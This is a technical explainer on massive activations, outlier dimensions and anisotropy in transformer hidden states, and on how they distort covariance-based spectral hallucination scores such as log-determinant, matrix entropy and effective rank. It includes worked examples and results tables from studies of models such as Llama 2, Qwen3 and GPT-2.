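# Outlier dimensions and anisotropy in transformer hidden states, and how they distort covariance-based hallucination scores

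## Background: hidden states, covariance matrices and spectral scores

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece after another. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is fluent but false. One family of hallucination detectors uses the network's hidden states, the long vectors it computes for every piece of text, instead of the wording of the answer. These detectors collect some of the hidden states in a matrix and compute a spectral score from the matrix's eigenvalues, assuming that hidden states spread over more directions when the answer is false.

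Hidden states also have properties that may be unrelated to truth. A few entries, known as massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. Certain coordinates, called outlier dimensions, have a far larger mean or variance than the others across many tokens. Hidden states also tend to point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy. Any of these can dominate the eigenvalues. Whether that harms a detector depends on what the detector computes and how its users measure success.

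### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer consists of an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer's update. The size d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

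Each transformer block adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The hidden state is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all blocks so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it.

Transformers also contain normalization steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size, and one might expect these to keep large values in check. In most current models they don't, because of where they sit. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update of block i as

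hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ)), with RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖,

where Fᵢ is the block's computation and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The normalization acts on the copy that enters the block. The hᵢ in front of the plus sign goes through unscaled.

Suppose d = 4 and the hidden state is (100, 1, 1, 1). The normalized copy is about (2.00, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). If the block computes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) from it, the new hidden state is (100.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5), which still has the large value. Only a block that outputs roughly −100 in that coordinate would remove it. If the first entry were 1,000 instead, the normalized copy would be about (2.00, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). This is nearly the same vector, so the block would compute nearly the same output. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) makes the general point that a block responds to the direction of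 the hidden state far more than to its scale, so a coordinate can grow very large with little effect on the forward computation.

This arrangement, called pre-norm, replaced the post-norm arrangement of the first transformers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares the two. Post-norm is y = LN(f(x) + x), where LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries before rescaling. Pre-norm is y = f(LN(x)) + x, and it became the standard because exploding gradients made post-norm training unstable. Post-norm rescales the sum itself, which regulates the size of the hidden state at every step. Pre-norm lacks this regulation, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes each block as receiving normalized input but having to update an ever larger main path. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) also notes that the lengths of the vectors in the stream grow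 with depth. Pre-norm models normalize once more after the final layer, just before the prediction, but a detector that reads the stream at a middle layer gets the vectors without that normalization.

### From vectors to a spectrum

A detector arranges m hidden states as the columns of a d × m matrix H. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues) takes the columns from a single answer, one per token. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers to the same question and takes one column from each.

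The Gram matrix of these columns is G = HᵀH, an m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of hᵢ and hⱼ. This entry is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. If tokens are stored as rows instead, the same matrix is written HHᵀ. An eigenvalue of G is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Gv = λv. G has m eigenvalues, none negative, conventionally listed in decreasing order λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the columns of H along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues sum to the total squared length of the columns. The singular values of H are the square roots of these eigenvalues, σᵢ = √λᵢ.

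A covariance matrix, in the usual statistical sense, records how the d coordinates vary together around their average:

C = (1/m) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ,

where h̄ is the average of the m vectors. C is d × d and usually much larger than G. But if one subtracts h̄ from every column before forming the Gram matrix, the nonzero eigenvalues of the two agree up to the factor 1/m. So the choice between the small table and the large one is a matter of convenience, and the subtraction is what counts. The hallucination literature uses the word "covariance" loosely here. Sriramanan and colleagues apply it to HᵀH with nothing subtracted at all.

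Subtracting h̄ from every vector makes the data sample-centred and removes what all the vectors share. Feature-centring instead subtracts from each vector's entries the average of that vector's own entries. Chen and colleagues use feature-centring, computing Σ = Zᵀ J Z, where Z holds one column per answer, J = I − (1/d)11ᵀ and 1 is the vector of d ones. J removes a single fixed direction out of d, the one in which all coordinates are equal. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that hidden states already have almost no component along that direction, even in models trained without mean subtraction. Feature-centring therefore removes very little, and a direction that all answers share usually remains.

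A small example without outliers shows the difference. Take three hidden states with d = 4:

h₁ = (2, −2, 0, 0), h₂ = (2, 0, −2, 0), h₃ = (2, 0, 0, −2).

Each vector has squared length 8 and each pair has inner product 4, so G has 8 on the diagonal and 4 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 16, 4 and 4, and the singular values of H are 4, 2 and 2. The eigenvalue 16 comes from the component the three vectors share. Feature-centring changes nothing because the entries of each vector already sum to zero. Sample-centring subtracts the average (2, −⅔, −⅔, −⅔) from each vector and leaves eigenvalues of 4, 4 and 0.

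### Four statistics

**The mean log-determinant** averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

(1/m) Σᵢ ln λᵢ = (2/m) Σᵢ ln σᵢ.

The determinant of G is the product of its eigenvalues, and it equals the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, so the statistic is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions. In the example it is (1/3) ln(16 · 4 · 4) = 1.85. An eigenvalue of zero would make the logarithm minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues add a small constant, α = 0.001, to every eigenvalue. They justify the statistic as a differential entropy, the continuous version of Shannon's measure of uncertainty, because the entropy of a Gaussian distribution is half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix plus a constant. The match is loose, because the formula uses the covariance of the embeddings around their mean, and feature-centring does not remove that mean.

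**Matrix entropy** first divides the eigenvalues by their sum, so that overall size drops out:

−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ, with qᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses this entropy to compare the layers of language models. The entropy is low when a few directions dominate and reaches its maximum, ln m, when the spread is even. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) likens it to the log-determinant, which reflects how much volume the data occupy. In the example, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is 0.87, compared with a maximum of 1.10.

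**Effective rank** is the exponential of the same kind of entropy, computed on singular values:

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

One can read the result as the number of directions in use. Here the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 2.83 out of 3. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) credits effective rank to Roy and Vetterli but computes it from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. These eigenvalues are squared singular values, and squaring increases the largest value's share, so this version would give 2.38 on the example's Gram matrix. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if both papers use singular values or both use eigenvalues.

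**The count within a factor τ** is the number of singular values that come close enough to the largest:

D = number of i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ, with τ > 1.

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) introduced this count as a hallucination score. It equals the number of Gram matrix eigenvalues that are at least λ₁/τ². In the example, the singular value ratios σ₁/σᵢ are 1, 2 and 2, so the count is 3 for τ = 3 and 1 for τ = 1.5.

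The table repeats these values alongside those for the sample-centred vectors and for three orthogonal vectors of the same length, whose eigenvalues are 8, 8 and 8. The log-determinants include α = 0.001.

| Statistic | Example, uncentred or feature-centred | Example, sample-centred | Perpendicular vectors, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-determinant | 1.85 | −1.38 | 2.08 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
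| Effective rank | 2.83 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Count, τ = 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Count, τ = 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every statistic is at least as high for the perpendicular vectors as for the uncentred example, as a measure of spread should be. Centring lowers most of the values, but at τ = 1.5 it raises the count from 1 to 2, because the count is relative to the largest singular value, which falls from 4 to 2. Doubling every entry of H adds ln 4 (about 1.39) to the mean log-determinant, apart from the tiny effect of α, and leaves the other three statistics unchanged.

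A wide spread among the hidden states of several sampled answers can point to a hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) observes that a model without a firm basis for an answer often gives different answers from one sample to the next, and different meanings should produce vectors that point in different directions. This test misses an error that the model repeats every time. The link is more conjectural for a single answer. Raimondi and colleagues suppose that the hidden states behind a false claim contain traces of counter-evidence or doubt as well as the claim itself. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) starts from the intuition that the hidden states of coherent answers concentrate along a few directions, while those of uncertain answers scatter.

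### AUROC

Researchers usually evaluate hallucination scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores above a random correct one, with ties counting one half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks for their method, which compares the meanings of sampled answers.

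Suppose two hallucinated answers score 1.9 and 1.5, and three correct ones score 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding 10 to every score keeps each pair in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, state the general rule that AUROC depends only on ranks, so no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change it. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this pair by pair, and adds that a transformation that merges different scores into ties can change the AUROC. Some differences between implementations therefore don't affect AUROC. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses base-10 rather than natural logarithms in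 its mean log-determinant, which multiplies every score by 0.43 but keeps their order.

A shift that differs from answer to answer can change the ranking. If only the correct answer at 1.6 gains half a point, it rises to 2.1 and outranks the hallucinated answer at 1.9 as well as the one at 1.5, and the AUROC drops to 4/6, or 0.67. Similarly, a large component in the hidden states distorts the ranking if its contribution to the scores varies for reasons unrelated to truth, but not if it adds the same amount to every score.

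*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in real hidden states. Yeats and colleagues fed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct templated answers with correct or wrong numbers and computed the mean log-determinant over the tokens. For the largest errors, the AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on the years of historical events and 0.53 on counting words. When the three subjects were pooled, it was 0.57. Part of that drop may come from the choice of layer, since each figure is for the best layer in its own test and the pooled test used a single layer for all three subjects. But typical scores also differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues then rescaled each score against the scores of the same response with slightly altered numbers, which cancels the subject's offset. On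 the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96.

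## Massive activations: where they appear and how they form

A few entries in a transformer's hidden states are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of them. An entry counts as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens at that layer. For a short sentence, Meta's Llama 2 7B computes roughly 40,000 entries per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. In the 70-billion-parameter version, some values exceeded 15,000.

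### Coordinates, tokens and layers

To find out where these values sit, Sun, Chen and colleagues ran several models on 100 text sequences of 4,096 tokens each. The coordinates turned out to be the same for every input. The tokens depend on the model:

| Model | Largest value | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first period or newline |
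| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 follows the pattern of Llama 2 13B, while Mistral 7B, Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B follow that of Mixtral. In the two smaller Llama models, none of the coordinates with massive activations is large at most tokens, so massive activations and outlier dimensions are separate phenomena.

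In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In the 13B model, they first appear at layer 4. Instruction fine-tuning mostly leaves their values and positions unchanged.

### Setting them to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues then set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. In Llama 2 13B, this raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In the 7B model, perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm.

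Setting the massive activations to their average over other texts also left perplexity in the 7B model unchanged at 5.47. The model depends on the value being present but hardly uses its variation between inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases, meaning constants that the model adds regardless of the input. Since replacing them with their average doesn't affect the predictions, they are unlikely to be much help in detecting whether a particular answer is hallucinated.

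Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They also began each text with the usual start marker, which Sun, Chen and colleagues had mostly left out. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
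| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean works in every model tested, but setting them to zero can do anything from no damage to breaking the model completely. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. Models whose values jump up in the first layers, stay flat and drop at the end tend to be damaged more, but the pattern is weak, and Gemma 7B breaks without following it. The size of the activations is also a poor predictor. Some values in Google's Gemma 3 models exceed the limit of about 65,500 in the common 16-bit number format float16, yet zeroing them in the 12B version raises perplexity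 only from 5.49 to 5.52. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations at all in OLMo 2 7B.

### One layer creates the value

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through the residual stream in several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks write them into the stream. Middle blocks add amounts typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those coordinates, so the large values persist. One or a few late blocks then cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

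*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the layer where massive activations emerge. In its main example, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, this is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's hidden state is about as large as any other token's, and two steps inside the layer then enlarge it.

The first step is the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block, which rescales each token's vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. At layer 7, the first token's vector lies mostly along coordinates with large weights, so its normalized copy is much longer than those of other tokens. The feed-forward block then amplifies this copy far more than the others.

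When Shi and colleagues removed the normalization, the first token still had massive activations, but much smaller ones. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still arose in the middle layers but faded with depth. The feed-forward block therefore seems to be the main source of massive activations, and the normalization mostly sets their size.

They found such a layer in all ten models they examined, always among the first seven. For Qwen3 8B they report layer 7, which agrees with the result of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B they report layer 6, but a later study of a derived model found massive activations in the output of the second layer. The studies use different criteria, which may explain the difference. Either way, the hidden states that a detector reads from a middle layer contain massive activations.

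### A single coordinate sets it off

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed random five-token sequences to Llama 3.2 1B and compared the normalized vectors entering the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894, which they call the gating channel, and absolute values below 2 in all other coordinates. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in that coordinate.

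To test whether a large value in coordinate 894 alone was enough to produce massive activations, they filled the block's input with random numbers from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values, and swapped the largest one into that coordinate. The output had massive activations, but not when they put the same number in coordinate 0 or 1742 instead.

The reason lies in how the feed-forward block multiplies. In most current models it computes

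FFN(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h is the normalized vector, the three W's are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.

Now suppose that one entry of h has a positive value x much larger than the rest. Let gⱼ and uⱼ be the weights that connect this entry to the j-th intermediate unit through W_gate and W_up, and let wⱼ be the j-th column of W_down. The up-projection gives about uⱼx. The gate gives about gⱼx if gⱼ is positive and about zero if it is negative. Multiplying the two yields

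FFN(h) ≈ x² · Σⱼ gⱼuⱼwⱼ, summed over the units with gⱼ > 0.

The output grows with the square of x, so by this formula a value of 8.8 produces about 77 times the output of a value of 1, although the approximation is only accurate for large x. The sum contains only learned weights, so the input affects only the output's size, not its direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single column of W_down accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients in the sum. That column has a few very large entries, which become the massive activations.

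Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in all six models they studied, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its position differs from model to model, and in three of them the trigger is a large negative value. In five of the six, the gating involves two or three columns, but these have nearly the same shape.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues had already derived a quadratic form for Llama 2 7B. In their version, each affected output coordinate k is approximately

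FFN(h)ₖ ≈ cₖ (s · h)²,

where s is a direction shared by all the affected coordinates and cₖ is a constant. This explains why the coordinates become massive together and in fixed proportions. The four largest values in Llama 2 7B fit the pattern: they occupy two coordinates at two tokens, and 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7. However, the derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its whole input nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues checked this by comparing the vector before and after SiLU. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, so the assumption fails in some models. Their own derivation avoids it, since only the few units that dominate the sum have to pass through the gate.

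Neither derivation covers every architecture. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced massive activations in these models to a few "super experts".

### Why the first token

Since no tokens precede the first one, it can attend only to itself, and its attention block reduces to a fixed linear map. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map turns almost any token towards the direction s. They placed every vocabulary token in first position in seven models, and in each model more than 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there but rarely did in later positions. Most of the tokens that did not develop them in first position were characters from rare scripts, whose embeddings had barely changed during training.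 Periods and newlines can behave similarly because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers.

A hidden state with massive activations hardly depends on the token that produced it. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of different tokens point in different directions before the block that creates the massive activations and in almost the same direction after it. Shi and colleagues found the same for the first token in Qwen3 4B, using questions, mathematics problems and other texts from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. The test is fair because Qwen3 does not put a start marker before the text, so the first token differs between texts.

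If every input begins with the same marker, the first token's hidden state is exactly the same at every layer for every question and answer, because it doesn't depend on the tokens that follow.

### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention but carry little meaning. For each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The head converts these comparisons into weights that sum to one, then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. It must therefore distribute all of its attention among the tokens even when none of them has useful information to retrieve.

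Normalization makes a token with massive activations easy for attention heads to target. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values average about 2,557 and −1,507. RMSNorm, before its learned weights, turns them into about 55 and −33, while an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. The attention block therefore receives nearly the same sparse vector every time and computes nearly the same key from it. Many heads learn queries that match this key. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on these tokens starting in the layer after the massive activations appear. The tokens then add almost the same vector to the attention output at every later position, so the massive activations act as a bias.

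Mao and colleagues tested the link by overwriting the gating channel of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B. The first token normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Its share stayed near that level for every setting down to −2.5, including zero, but fell to about 46% at −7.5 or below. Removing the channel's large value is therefore not enough to weaken the sink. Weakening it requires pushing the channel far in the opposite direction. Probably either other coordinates contribute or the sink can persist with smaller values.

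Training experiments favour a looser connection. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models and gave one of them an extra learned key and value in each head, so that attention had somewhere else to go. That model did not develop massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and recorded the largest activation together with the sink ratio, a measure of how prevalent attention sinks are:

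| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Standard, without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

An extra normalization step shrinks the massive activations sevenfold but leaves the attention sinks almost unchanged. So sinks do not require massive activations, and a model can do without either one without increasing perplexity. The size of a model's largest activation depends partly on its design and training recipe.

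It is still unclear why standard training produces massive activations. McClendon and colleagues build on a theory that a large hidden state at the sink protects the sink from the gradients that accumulate there during training. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the rise of massive activations closely tracks a model's accuracy when its token embeddings are perturbed.

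### Growth during training

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied how massive activations form in Pythia, a family of nine EleutherAI models with public snapshots from throughout training. They tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median, because the smallest models never reach the thresholds of Sun, Chen and colleagues. Massive activations are absent at the start of training. When training ends at 143,000 steps, the ratio is 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

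The course depends on depth. In the middle layers the ratio climbs roughly logarithmically and is usually still rising when training ends. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaks early, then declines, and remains much smaller. One formula fits both patterns:

f(t) = A e^(−βx) ln x + K, with x = γt + t₀,

where t is the training step and the other letters are constants fitted for each layer. If β is near zero the curve is a plain logarithm, and a larger β gives a peak followed by decay. The formula explains 98.4% of the variance on average over 188 layers, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues have no theoretical derivation for it.

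Which coordinates become massive varies by chance between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three runs of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, and found no overlap between the runs' three largest coordinates. In the run they followed closely, the same three coordinates remained the largest from about step 4,000. Their share of the token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. Each model therefore needs its own list of coordinates to remove, even if it shares an architecture with another model.

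### What reaches a spectral score

In Llama 2 7B, entries of 2,557 and −1,507 give a token's vector a squared length of about 8.8 million. An ordinary token with entries of 0.5, more than twice the median, in all 4,096 coordinates would have a squared length of only 1,024. In a Gram matrix of 100 such ordinary tokens and one token with massive activations, that one token would supply 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, which is enough to bring the matrix entropy close to zero. A second token with massive activations, such as a period, would mostly enlarge the same eigenvalue because its vector points in nearly the same direction.

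Massive activations are nearly constant only relative to their own size. The two values in Llama 2 7B vary by about 5.5% between texts (one standard deviation). If both rise by that much, the squared length of the hidden state grows by about a million, nearly as much as a thousand ordinary tokens would add. In Llama 2 13B the variation is about 1%. Only the first token carries massive activations there, so all of the variation must come from differences in the opening token, and starting every text with the same marker would remove it. Some models also have massive activations at punctuation or common words. In those models, the number of such tokens depends on how the text is written, which can shift a score regardless of whether the text is true.

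Massive activations affect a covariance-based score only if the matrix includes a token that has them, at a layer where they appear. A detector that uses every prompt and answer token from a middle layer will almost always include the first token, which has them. If it uses only answer tokens, it leaves out the first token of the prompt but may still include a period or an "and" with a massive activation, depending on the model.

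## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions across ordinary tokens

If a detector skips every token with a massive activation, the remaining tokens still have outlier dimensions and share a large mean vector. Massive activations, outlier dimensions and the shared mean are easy to confuse, but centring and leaving out tokens affect them differently.

### A test that separates them

Take the hidden states of many tokens at one layer and compute the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of each coordinate. The average squared length of the vectors is then exactly

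average of ‖h‖² = Σᵢ μᵢ² + Σᵢ σᵢ².

If the squared means make up much of the total, the vectors share a large mean. If one or a few coordinates supply most of either sum, they are outlier dimensions. If leaving out the first token and a few others makes a coordinate look ordinary, its size came from massive activations. The shared mean can also lie almost entirely in one coordinate, which is then an outlier dimension.

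The table shows the test's results on four artificial datasets. Each has 1,000 vectors with 100 random coordinates, which have mean 0 and variance 1 except as stated. Average cosine, the usual measure of anisotropy, is the average cosine similarity of random pairs of vectors (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths). A dash means the mean vector is negligible.

| Data | Average cosine | Largest coordinate's share of squared mean | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
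|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate has mean 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| One coordinate has mean 10 | 0.50 | 100% | 1% |
| One coordinate has variance 100 | 0.00 | – | 50% |
| One vector has an entry of 1,000 | 0.00 | – | 91%; 1% without that vector |

Average cosine is the same for the first two datasets and does not register the problem in the last two.

In real models, the shared mean is often the dominant direction. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports that, in the inputs to a late feed-forward block of Qwen3 0.6B, nearly every token has a positive cosine similarity with the mean vector. This vector aligns most strongly with the direction of the largest singular value. Sample-centring would remove the shared mean.

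### Average cosine by layer

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured average cosine similarity in every layer of GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. BERT is a transformer that reads text in both directions, and ELMo is an older recurrent network. Each estimate used 1,000 word occurrences sampled at random from collections of short sentences.

If the vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average similarity between random words would be close to zero. It was well above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, and it generally rose with depth. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply until two random words in layer 12 had almost perfect similarity. BERT was an exception at the end, where the average fell sharply from the second-to-last layer to the last.

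Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and that high anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it. A raw similarity therefore means little without a baseline. If random words have an average similarity of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random pairs. After this subtraction, GPT-2's vectors for words in the same sentence were no more alike than its vectors for words from different sentences.

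### One to three coordinates carry most of it

A cone could involve all coordinates or only a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, settled this by splitting cosine similarity into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Averaging the i-th term over many pairs gives coordinate i's contribution, and the contributions add up to the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel computed these contributions from 500,000 Wikipedia token pairs for BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 coordinates. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine.

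They also removed the largest contributors and computed r² between the similarities before and after removal. A low r² means that the removed coordinates largely determined which pairs looked similar. The table gives the layer with the highest average cosine in each model.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of largest coordinate | Share of largest three | r² without one | r² without three |
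|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the other entries average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. At its mean value, that coordinate adds 32,400 to a vector's squared length, compared with about 460 from the other 767 coordinates combined.

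Even at layer 6, halfway through each model, three coordinates supply between 74% and 96% of the average cosine. This concentration is absent only in the early layers of some models. At layer 2 of XLNet, for example, the largest share is 4% and the average cosine is just 0.05. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that assign each word a single fixed vector, no coordinate supplies more than about 11%. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers.

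The r² columns matter more for detection than the shares do. A coordinate with the same large value at every token pushes all similarities towards 1 but hardly changes how the pairs rank, while a coordinate that varies a lot can reorder them even if its mean is zero. GPT-2's largest coordinate in layer 12 behaves mostly like a constant, since r² stays at 0.82 without it, but BERT's in layer 11 determines nearly all of the variation in similarity.

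Some of this variation comes from special tokens. The outlier dimensions responded strongly to periods and to the first position, where massive activations also occur. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, first tokens had an average pairwise similarity above 0.99. But tokens in other positions averaged 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, so leaving out the first token does not remove the anisotropy.

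### Standardizing the coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether outlier dimensions hide useful information in the remaining coordinates. They standardized each coordinate:

zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over a corpus. Every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1. Unlike whitening, standardization leaves correlations between coordinates in place.

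For the comparison they used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets, which people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 sentences and measured how closely the model's ranking of the pairs by similarity matched the ranking by human ratings. Standardizing improved the match in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. The last layers seemed to lose much of their information about word meaning when the vectors weren't standardized, but after standardizing they did as well as the middle layers or better.

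Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Sample-centring a detector's matrix has the same limit, because it doesn't change any coordinate's variance. Replacing each entry with its rank within the vector helped in every layer of all four models, though often less than standardizing.

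The model may still use the outlier dimensions even though the similarities improve without them, which matters when deciding whether a detector should remove them.

### Why average cosine is a poor measure of isotropy

Data are isotropic if their variance is the same in every direction, so that the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, whatever the mean. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) shows that average cosine similarity, however, depends mainly on the mean. It is near 1 for an isotropic cloud of points far from the origin, and near 0 for a cloud centred on the origin, even if the variance is 75 along one axis and 1 along the other. Subtracting the mean therefore makes any data look isotropic by this measure.

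Their alternative, IsoScore, starts from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix, rescales them to a standard length and measures how far they are from being equal. Written out, the steps reduce to

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), with k = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

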